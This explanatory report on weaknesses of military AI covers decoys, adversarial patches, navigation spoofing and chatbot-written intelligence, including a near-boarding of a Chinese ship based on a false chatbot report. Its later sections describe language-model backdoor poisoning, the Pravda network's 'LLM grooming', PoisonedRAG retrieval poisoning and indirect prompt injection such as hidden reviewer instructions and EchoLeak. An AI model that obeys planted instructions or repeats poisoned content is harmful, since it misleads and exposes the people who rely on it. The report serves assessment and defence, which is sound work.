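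Aaron Conti argued in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, that the United States should poison the data behind adversaries' military AI as covert action. Covert action is the legal category for operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. US law requires the president to approve such operations in a written finding and to inform Congress's intelligence committees.

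Poisoning an adversary's training data is attractive because one peacetime operation could weaken every weapon that uses the affected model, without killing anybody at the time. If a weapon then failed, its owner might blame poor engineering. An owner who did find a backdoor might stop trusting its clean models too.

But the attacker could not easily find out whether the operation had worked. TNO's results changed sharply with small changes in patch size, and an intelligence agency would rarely get to test its trigger on the enemy's finished model. The enemy might also remove the backdoor unknowingly by retraining the model, replacing it or filtering the data. Commanders would be unwise to risk soldiers' lives on an untested backdoor.

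Poisoned open data can also affect people who were not the target. The image collection that an adversary downloads may also be used to train an ally's weapons or a civilian car. Poisoning the adversary's private data instead would reduce this risk, but it would require an agent or an intrusion, and the method would lose much of its cost advantage.

A backdoor that makes launchers look like lorries could also endanger nearby civilians. It might protect the launchers for a while, but once the adversary noticed, it would have a reason to distrust the label "lorry" and fire at lorries generally. The law of war prohibits killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. It is unsettled whether that covers making the enemy's software classify soldiers as civilians, and a government would need an answer before approving IARPA's military-patch example as an operation.

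Covert poisoning therefore seems more practical against language models, where a few hundred documents may be enough, than against vehicle recognition, where the only published military test needed far more conspicuous changes. The United States would be vulnerable to the same method, because its developers also rely on open data and its main targeting platform reportedly uses a commercial language model.

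## Detecting decoys and false signals in live inputs

A recognition model with clean training data and good test scores can still fail, because the opponent controls part of what its sensors pick up. Soldiers can paint a lorry, put a wooden decoy launcher in a field or transmit a false navigation signal without touching the software. The false input arrives through the same cameras and receivers as genuine data, so inspecting the training data won't expose it. An assessor has to know what the system computes from each input and what other onboard data could contradict it.

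### What an attack drone computes

A drone sent to destroy lorries on a distant road first needs to know its own position. Its satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts those times into distances and calculates the one position that fits them all. The receiver processes false signals in the same way and produces a wrong position that looks just as exact.

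Near the target, a recognition model draws boxes around the objects in each video frame and gives each box a class and a score. The software reports objects whose scores exceed a threshold. Once a person or the software has picked a target, the drone stores an image of the target and follows it even if it moves, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains. On one Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

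A decoy must fool both the model and the operator when a person chooses the target, but only the software when the drone chooses it. With the "target lock" that many Ukrainian drones use, an operator chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack if it loses the link, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A Russian Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people had chosen its own target, judging by a wreckage analysis reported in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026).

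### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy is a harmless object made to score above the model's threshold, while camouflage lowers a real target's score below it. Raising the threshold rejects more decoys but misses more camouflaged targets. Since no threshold solves both problems, the system needs additional information about the object.

The best-documented count of strikes on decoys comes from NATO's 11-week bombing of Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999, which did not involve recognition models. Afterwards, a NATO team visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. It confirmed 26 kills on site and credited another 67 on other evidence (Castle, 1999, *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*). Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 9 were strikes on decoys, and the team could not confirm 60.

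Decoys drew at least 6% of the 162 strikes that remain after removing duplicates, and 43% if every unconfirmed strike hit a decoy. They could have drawn most of the strikes only if at least 13 of the 67 credited strikes also hit decoys. That is possible because the team accepted a pilot's report if one other source, such as cockpit video, supported it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* disputes the claim that pilots mostly hit decoys, and its *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* calls the team's count conservative. NDU Press (2019) reports that the Serbian commander, who had reason to understate the damage, admitted losing 13 tanks. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal. If Serbia had deployed 300 tanks there, as NDU Press reports, at most 50 were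 lost or damaged, compared with NATO's figure of 93. Repairs and imprecise counting could explain part of the gap. The decoys sometimes worked, but the evidence is too weak to establish how often.

Decoys also corrupted the records. The Associated Press (1999) reported that NATO first claimed hits on 110 tanks and later reduced its damage figures because some targets turned out to be decoys or vehicles that pilots had hit several times. A strike on a decoy wastes a bomb, and if staff record it as a destroyed tank, planners will expect one tank fewer than the enemy has.

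Decoys can waste much more expensive weapons. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least 10 Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing the decoys' success, but the sequence of events is plausible. A person or software mistook the decoy in the drone's video for a real launcher, so the missiles themselves could have worked perfectly.

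Russia uses flying decoys as well. It launched about 5,166 Shahed-type drones, including decoys, in August 2026, according to an estimate in UA.News' *KrattWorks develops target drone to simulate jet-powered Shaheds*. Air-defence crews who treat every drone as armed waste ammunition on unarmed ones, but if they hold fire on suspected decoys, they let an armed drone through each time they are wrong.

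Camouflage causes automatic targeting to miss targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged. This is a spoken estimate without test data or a false positive rate. But Matviyuk's company builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. In the version Air Force Times carried, he also says that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage.

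CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more optimistic. It reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that its average recognition range in combat is 1 km. Both accounts could be right, because a model may outperform a tired operator on the kinds of camouflage in its training data and still miss most guns hidden in other ways. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes crews that cover guns with netting, branches and logs, and lower and bury the barrels between firings. It also reports that models sometimes mistake glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check the automatic locks.

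Some decoys are easy to expose with a second kind of measurement. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. A painted bomber has no height, so radar or a photograph from a low angle would reveal that it is fake. A wooden launcher has no engine heat and leaves no fresh tracks. Opponents can imitate some of these features, but each one makes the decoy more expensive, and a cheap decoy is worthwhile only as long as it costs much less than the weapon it attracts.

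### Tyres and striped lorries

In 2023 photographs appeared of Russian aircraft with car tyres on their wings. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres by saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. A person can still see that it is a bomber. The tyres alter the outline and surface that a model learned to associate with aircraft, which creates a deliberate distribution shift.

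Russian crews seem to have applied the same idea to lorries in June 2026, when Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against supply routes up to 200 km behind the front. RFE/RL published pictures of military vehicles painted in zebra stripes and, soon afterwards, in black-and-white swirls. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that the paint could work better than many people realise, but only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its models on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern.

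Nobody has published a detection rate for a bomber covered in tyres or a lorry painted with stripes. The stripes also make the lorry conspicuous to a human operator, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, says that people always authorise the strikes. The paint could still protect a lorry if the operator looks only at objects that the model has flagged.

Training a model to recognise more variations can also make it more likely to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. A model with narrow classes is easier to evade but less likely to attack a civilian vehicle that looks slightly military. An update that finds more striped lorries may also flag more brightly painted delivery vans, so an assessor should retest the false positive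 rate on civilian vehicles after every update against new camouflage.

Camouflage is also hard to notice from the model's output, because a missed lorry produces no alert. The most direct check is to have people review a random sample of footage in which the model found nothing. If 30 out of 1,000 such clips show military vehicles, the model has missed a target in about 3% of its "empty" clips. If that share rises suddenly in one district, new camouflage is one likely cause, and staff can then collect images for retraining.

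### Patterned patches seen from the air

Tyres and stripes require no knowledge of a particular model, but an *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern designed to mislead a specific one. Using the target model or a substitute, the attacker works out which changes to the image most increase the model's errors, and repeats this until the pattern is effective.

In 2022 RAND, a US research organisation, tested whether adversarial attacks could hide military objects. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues began with a digital experiment on how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, and attacked it assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge.

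| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Both | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even an attacker who didn't know the weights or training data made the classifier almost useless. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping both secret. This makes the attacker's job harder, but in this experiment complete secrecy preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. The attack also changed pixels throughout the picture, which an opponent normally can't do without breaking into the computer.

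The second experiment was closer to battlefield conditions. The researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep and used a drone at heights of up to 400 feet to film it driving through desert and dense foliage. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. In a preliminary digital test, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they disrupted the models when the drone flew low, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working once it was above about 100 feet.

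Distance explains much of the loss. With the same lens, an object's width in the picture shrinks in proportion to its distance, so a pattern that the camera can just resolve from 30 metres would have to be ten times as wide at 300 metres. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, at realistic surveillance distances, patches would have to be at least the size of football fields, which rules out using them on moving vehicles. A longer lens would make smaller patterns readable again, but the attacker cannot know in advance which lens or angle the drone will use. A pattern designed to be seen from above looks squashed from an oblique angle, and part of it may be out of sight.

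The attacker also has to keep fooling the detector over time. At 30 video frames a second, a patch that succeeds in 99% of frames still fails once every 3.3 seconds on average, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough to track a vehicle. The 3.3-second figure is probably too favourable to the defender, because successive frames are nearly identical. Failures will tend to cluster, and a drone holding one angle might go much longer without a correct detection. A drone that circles its target gets more varied views, so it would benefit more from the patch's occasional failures.

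The distance argument is strongest for surveillance aircraft. Attack drones fly up to the target, so a patch may become readable in the last moments of the approach. But at 100 km/h a drone covers its last 30 metres in about a second, which leaves little time for the pattern to break a lock. A slow drone inspecting a parked vehicle from 30 metres up would be more vulnerable to the patch.

Cruder methods often did as well or better in RAND's other tests. Adding simulated small metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32, but training on similar images brought it back to 56. A sophisticated attack on a speaker-recognition system reduced its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while a simple distortion of the recording reduced it to 32%. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the related point that ordinary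 cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who already has access to the network.

RAND concludes that the risk is lower than academic research suggests, which is convincing for the case it studied, a vehicle hiding from a distant camera. The report leaves decoys to future work, so its conclusion doesn't cover patterns that create false targets. Attackers may also have better access to a weapon's model than a defender assumes. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found readable, unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage of the Molniya. Every drone that crashes behind enemy lines could give the enemy a copy of its model, so an assessor should check whether the memory is encrypted and how quickly the developer can replace a model after a loss.

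Research on civilian cars gives more cause for concern, though at shorter distances. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys experiments in which a single patch hid pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors, and posters on the road made cars' detectors report objects that were not there. Nobody has shown that these attacks work against a military drone, but they give less reason to assume that an attack on one sensor will always leave the others unaffected.

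### False positions and false identities

An opponent can jam satellite navigation by drowning out the genuine signal, or spoof it by imitating that signal. A jammed receiver can usually detect that it has lost the satellites, but a spoofed one reports a position as usual. Encrypted military signals are much harder to spoof than civilian ones, but they can still be jammed.

The best-known example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell's hit rate in Ukraine had fallen from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russia adapted its electronic warfare. Two months later, the Washington Post reported, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that fewer than 10% of the shells were hitting their targets and that Ukraine had stopped using them. The two accounts may rest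 on overlapping data, and jamming probably explains more of the decline than spoofing. The shell's accuracy before the interference was soon no longer a useful guide to its performance. Scoring 7 hits would take an average of 10 shells at a 70% hit rate and about 117 at 6%.

New Scientist reported that in June 2017 at least 20 ships in the Black Sea found that their navigation receivers placed them at an airport some 32 km inland. The crews could see the mistake at once, but in open water they would have found it much harder to detect a false position a few kilometres from their true one.

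The other fault is in the messages that ships send. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio to other ships and shore stations through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS *Defender*, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported that live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa at the time. Somebody had apparently put false messages into the tracking data, and the ships' own receivers may have been working normally.

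AIS has no reliable way to prove who sent a message. An intelligence system that accepted the two tracks would record an incursion that never happened. If a coastal missile battery aimed at one of them, the missile would reach empty sea or lock onto the nearest ship. An enemy warship could also broadcast a merchant ship's identity, and a system that used AIS to rule out civilian targets would then rule out the warship. Systems should therefore treat AIS data as unverified and compare it with radar or a satellite image, though confirming a ship's position does not confirm its identity.

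Civil aircraft broadcast their positions in a similar way. These positions usually come from satellite navigation, so an aircraft whose receiver has accepted a false signal passes the error on to everybody tracking it. The coded replies of military IFF are harder to fake, but the Tornado shot down in 2003 showed why the lack of a reply is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

### A ten-minute consistency check

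An *inertial unit* measures acceleration and rotation and uses them to calculate how far a vehicle has moved from its last known position. It needs no outside signal, so a false radio transmission cannot deceive it directly, but its small errors add up. A good aircraft-grade unit drifts by about one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, an hour. After ten minutes it should disagree with the satellite position by about

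$$1{,}852 \times \frac{10}{60} \approx 309 \text{ metres}$$

Satellite navigation is normally accurate to a few metres, so almost all of the gap between the satellite and inertial positions should come from inertial drift. A gap of 3 km is nearly ten times the expected drift, so the system should stop relying on the satellite position until another source confirms it.

The alarm has to be set above 309 metres, because manufacturers commonly quote drift as a median, which half of all flights exceed. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that drift exceeds *k* times the median is

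$$2^{-k^2}$$

An alarm set at the median drift would go off by mistake on 50% of flights, one set at twice the median on about 6%, and one set at three times the median on about 0.2%. False alarms will be somewhat more common in practice, because real drift grows less evenly than these figures assume and a faulty unit produces more large errors than a bell curve predicts.

| Time since the last trusted position | Typical drift | Alarm at three times the drift |
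|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 309 m | 926 m |
| 30 minutes | 926 m | 2.8 km |
| 1 hour | 1.9 km | 5.6 km |
| 3 hours | 5.6 km | 16.7 km |

The same 3 km would not be unusual after an hour, when about 16% of healthy units would have drifted at least that far. A fixed limit of 3 km would therefore be too loose early in a flight and too strict later.

The check misses any false position that stays within the limit, and the limit grows as the flight goes on. A shift of 2 km after an hour would not trigger the alarm, though it could put a weapon over the wrong village. The check also fails if the software keeps correcting the inertial unit with the satellite position, as many navigation systems do. A gradual false shift can then contaminate both estimates, and both will be wrong in the same way. Keeping a second inertial estimate that the satellite position never corrects guards against this.

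Comparing satellite and inertial positions does not show which source is wrong, since an inertial unit can fail by itself. The comparison is of little use to the cheapest drones, whose small inertial sensors may drift by kilometres within minutes. It also cannot detect an error in the target's coordinates, so a missile whose two positions agreed could still fly to a school that a database lists as a naval base.

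A camera can provide a third estimate of position. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that work out where they are by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. Tomahawk missiles used scene matching in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that Russia is now fitting image-based navigation to its Geran attack drones so that they depend less on satellites.

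If the camera and the inertial unit agree and the satellite position differs, the satellite signal is probably wrong. But fog and cloud block the camera's view, open water has few landmarks, and snow or bombing can make the ground look different from the stored images. An assessor should find out how old those images are and on what share of test flights the camera failed to establish a position.

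### When the inputs conflict

A weapon that detects a conflict between its inputs can continue, fall back on another source or abort. Designers have to choose the response before launch, because the weapon may have lost contact with its operator by the time the conflict arises.

If a drone continues its attack after losing its signal, the opponent can't stop it simply by cutting that signal. UNIAN reported that during Ukraine's Spiderweb operation in June 2025, which Ukraine said hit 41 Russian aircraft, some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route, with warheads that activated automatically when they detected a target. Most large aircraft at a military airfield are legitimate targets, so hitting the wrong one was tolerable. Following the same rule on a road that civilians also use could kill them. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that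 an error on an autonomous flight of 200 km could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

Falling back means using whichever sources remain credible or, if the link still works, asking a person. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) lists inertial systems, ground triangulation and visual navigation as Ukraine's alternatives to satellites. These are less accurate. An error of 300 metres after ten minutes is acceptable while a drone crosses open country, but a small warhead that lands that far off will miss its target and may hit a house. A drone that reaches the area using a fallback therefore shouldn't make the final attack unless a camera or a person has confirmed the target.

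Aborting is usually the safest choice for bystanders near the target, but the mission fails and the weapon still has to come down somewhere. It also encourages interference, because if every drone turns back when it detects false signals, a transmitter protects the target as well as a missile battery would, for less money. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* quotes a description of a drone that can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it finds the satellites again. If a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the ship may be lost.

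The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon is about to hit the wrong thing, *V* the value of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one. Continuing is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*V* exceeds *pH*, which means

$$p < \frac{V}{V+H}$$

If the harm counts for nine times as much as the value, the chance of a mistake must be below 10%. No weapon can measure *p* exactly, but designers who use the formula must state how much doubt they will tolerate and why. The law of war also requires an attacker to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, however valuable the mission.

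Settling a conflict between sensors by majority vote can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have produced the wrong answer. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. US investigators found that a later version, which kept the path when the classification changed, would have prevented the collision.

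A weapon should keep tracking an object whose label keeps changing, and treat the changes as a reason not to fire. Averaging the model's scores across frames would hide the changes. For example, a tractor that resembles a launcher from one side might score 95% as a launcher in half the frames and 5% in the others. Its average would be 50%, the same as that of an object that scores 50% in every frame.

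Written rules don't prove how the complete weapon behaves, so an assessor should ask for trials in which testers deliberately create conflicts. Testers should introduce a false position before and after the weapon locks on, cut the operator's link at both stages, and put a civilian vehicle beside the chosen target. For each trial, they should record which input the weapon followed, whether the operator received a warning, and how long the weapon kept acting on its last authorisation. If an operator approved an attack on a lorry ten minutes ago and the drone has since lost sight of it, the trial should establish whether the drone requests new approval or attacks the next lorry it finds.

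## Verifying intelligence reports written with language models

A weapon can check its satellite position against its inertial sensors, but an officer who receives an intelligence report may see little beyond its conclusions. Analysts now use language models to help write these reports. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that the Pentagon has said more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. The Pentagon also plans to run models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

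### How a model produces an assessment

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying. A search system selects the stored passages closest to the question in wording or meaning. Software then combines the model's standing instructions, those passages and the question into one text and gives it to the model. The model writes its answer a few letters or a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. Both the passages and patterns from training influence that choice, but the finished sentence doesn't show what each contributed. The model may also cite a document that doesn't support the sentence.

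A language model's training data can skew the reports it writes. The data contains nothing about a war that began after training ended, and as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. Unbalanced data can also skew a report, even if nobody has tampered with it. If most of the training text about Chinese cargo in the Middle East concerned smuggled weapons, the model might be more likely to describe an ambiguous crate that way.

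Retrieval can skew a language model's output because the search system selects passages by relevance and doesn't check whether they are true. For example, an old report about another ship with a similar name may rank above the report about the right ship.

A language model can misread documents even when it has the right ones. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. The model summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make a claim broader than the original did. The error tends to make claims stronger, so that "may contain" becomes "contains". In another test that year, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists judged about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%.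 Both tests show which faults to look for, but their percentages don't give an error rate for a military chatbot today, because neither test used intelligence material and developers have since released better models.

A document can also contain instructions addressed to the model. Because the model receives documents and genuine instructions as one text, it may follow the document's instructions instead of treating them as source material.

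### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News, 2026) is one of the fullest summaries of the story.

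The episode began when US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list). A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and generated the finding that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

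Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

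CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Nobody has said publicly where the ship was going, what made officials look again, or whether the analyst had read the manifest before sending the report. No published account alleges that anybody manipulated the data or the chatbot.

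It is also unclear which step caused the error. To take an invented example, a manifest might list vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants need. The model could have misread such an entry, retrieved a passage about another shipment, or followed a suggestion in the analyst's question. Each of these errors needs a different fix, so an investigator would need the exact question, the retrieved passages and the first answer. An assessor of a similar system should check that it stores all three.

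The second use of AI probably made the error more dangerous. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard form. When an analyst needed hours to fill in that form, a finished report was some evidence that a person had weighed its sources. Software can now fill it in within seconds from an unchecked answer, and the reader can't tell the difference.

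According to Ynet, US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. The general standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 require US analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. These standards help only if people apply them under pressure, and veteran officials said that AI has increased the pressure to publish quickly. They also thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools. One source said that this kind of hallucination (plausible but false output) was not an isolated case in the intelligence community, but gave no count.

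### Many reports, one origin

The ship story shows that many reports can come from a single source. Within days, Israeli, Singaporean, Indian, Romanian and American outlets had published versions of it, all based on CNN's article. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* follows CNN's article closely, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* differ from it in places.

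| Detail | Fuller summaries | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the boarding party and the aircraft | Two sources for each (Israel National News) | All four sources (Ynet) |
| Who called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war" | One source (Știrile ProTV) | Two sources (The Indian Express, TechRadar) |
| Who combined secret and public material | The chatbot (Hindustan Times) | The analyst (The Indian Express) |
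| What the ship supposedly carried | Components of a nuclear weapons programme | "Nuclear arms" (TechRadar) |
| What US forces nearly did | Intercept and board the ship | Attack it (Engadget) |

Most of these changes make the story more dramatic or better supported than it was in CNN's report. The third would mislead an assessor, because the search system needs an audit if the chatbot itself searched the secret holdings, but may have played no part if the analyst pasted the material in.

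A letter from three senators adds no new evidence, though it could be mistaken for official confirmation. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspector general investigations into the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. Their letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. The senators sit on committees that can receive secret briefings, but nothing in the letter indicates that they had received one on this. The account of the ship incident therefore rests on one news organisation, CNN, and its four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN.

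The same thing can happen in an intelligence file. Suppose a local website falsely claims that rockets arrived last night at the warehouse in the river town. A news aggregator copies the claim, a blogger translates it, and an allied agency cites the blog. A chatbot then includes the claim in a summary of the web, and a second analyst writes a report from that summary. The commander now has five reports, in different words and from different organisations, that all derive from one false page.

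Bayes' rule puts a number on the damage. Let *L* be how many times more likely a report of rockets is when rockets are present than when they are absent, and let *k* be the number of independent origins. Then

$$\text{odds after the reports} = \text{odds before} \times L^{k}$$

Suppose that before any reports arrive, the chance that the rockets are there is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and that each independent report is four times as likely if they are there as if they are not.

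| Independent origins behind the five reports | Chance that the rockets are there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 91% |

An analyst who counts each report as separate evidence would put the chance at 91%, when the evidence supports 4%. A copied report adds weight only if whoever copied it checked something. The AFP news agency and Engadget both asked US authorities about the ship, which could have given them an independent source, but neither had received an answer when it published.

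Analysts were mistaking repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation long before language models existed. The US commission that examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found in 2005 that defence intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports from a single informant, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological-weapons plants that did not exist. Language models make this mistake harder to spot because they reword whatever they copy, so a search for identical sentences no longer finds the common origin.

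### The Pravda network and rival measurements

Someone who wants to mislead chatbots can produce the copies deliberately. The Pravda network is a group of websites, unconnected with the newspaper of that name, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described 193 of the sites in February 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the non-profit suggested that the articles might be intended for the programs that collect text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

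Researchers disagree about how well it works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

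Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure that summer in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots about claims linked to Russian disinformation, and 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. It counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources, a broader category than the Pravda network, whether or not the answers were false.

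| Study (all 2025) | Chatbots | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | Answers repeating one of 15 selected falsehoods | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | Answers repeating disinformation | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | Answers referring to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 4 | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |

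These figures are less contradictory than they look, because NewsGuard's prompts were more likely than ordinary questions to produce false answers. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and two thirds of its prompts pushed towards the false answer. It also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem, and it did not publish all its prompts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 11% of neutral questions brought up Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 24% of questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. For an ordinary question on a well-covered subject, the lower figures are probably the better guide. All these tests used models that the companies have since replaced.

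Reliable sources often publish little on military questions, though. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Pravda sites mainly to *data voids*, subjects on which there is so little reliable material that a search finds the propaganda instead. A question about last night's deliveries to a provincial warehouse would almost always fall into such a void. Tests that average results over well-known falsehoods may therefore understate the risk for intelligence work, where an opponent needs to plant only a few pages on a subject nobody else has written about. A tester could measure this risk by asking a chatbot about 100 obscure locations in the area of operations and counting the answers that rely on a single unreliable page.

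### Planted documents and hidden instructions

An attacker can change a model's answer to a chosen question by adding a few documents to the store it retrieves from. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PoisonedRAG*, using a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each chosen question, they added five false passages that closely matched its wording and supported a wrong answer. The search system gave the model its five top-ranked passages, which were mostly the planted ones. One model then gave the attacker's answer in 97% of cases, although the researchers had no access to the search system's inner workings.

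This attack requires the attacker to predict the question. That is hard for an encyclopaedia with millions of possible questions, but an opponent can easily predict that somebody will ask what is inside a suspected depot. The models in the experiment are old, and a newer one might notice when a planted passage contradicts common knowledge, but there is no common knowledge about the contents of one warehouse. Giving the model more passages per question made the attack less successful, because genuine passages then also influenced the answer, but did not eliminate it. Limiting how many passages can come from one origin would help more, but this only works if the store records where each passage came from.

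In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions to a language model in text the model will process, for instance to leave a certain site out of its summary. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, some in white text on a white page. A human reader wouldn't notice this text, but software that extracts the page's text passes it to the model. Captured documents and intercepted attachments could contain hidden instructions too.

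The damage can go beyond a biased summary if the tool can also search files or send messages. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let a single email make Microsoft's office assistant leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

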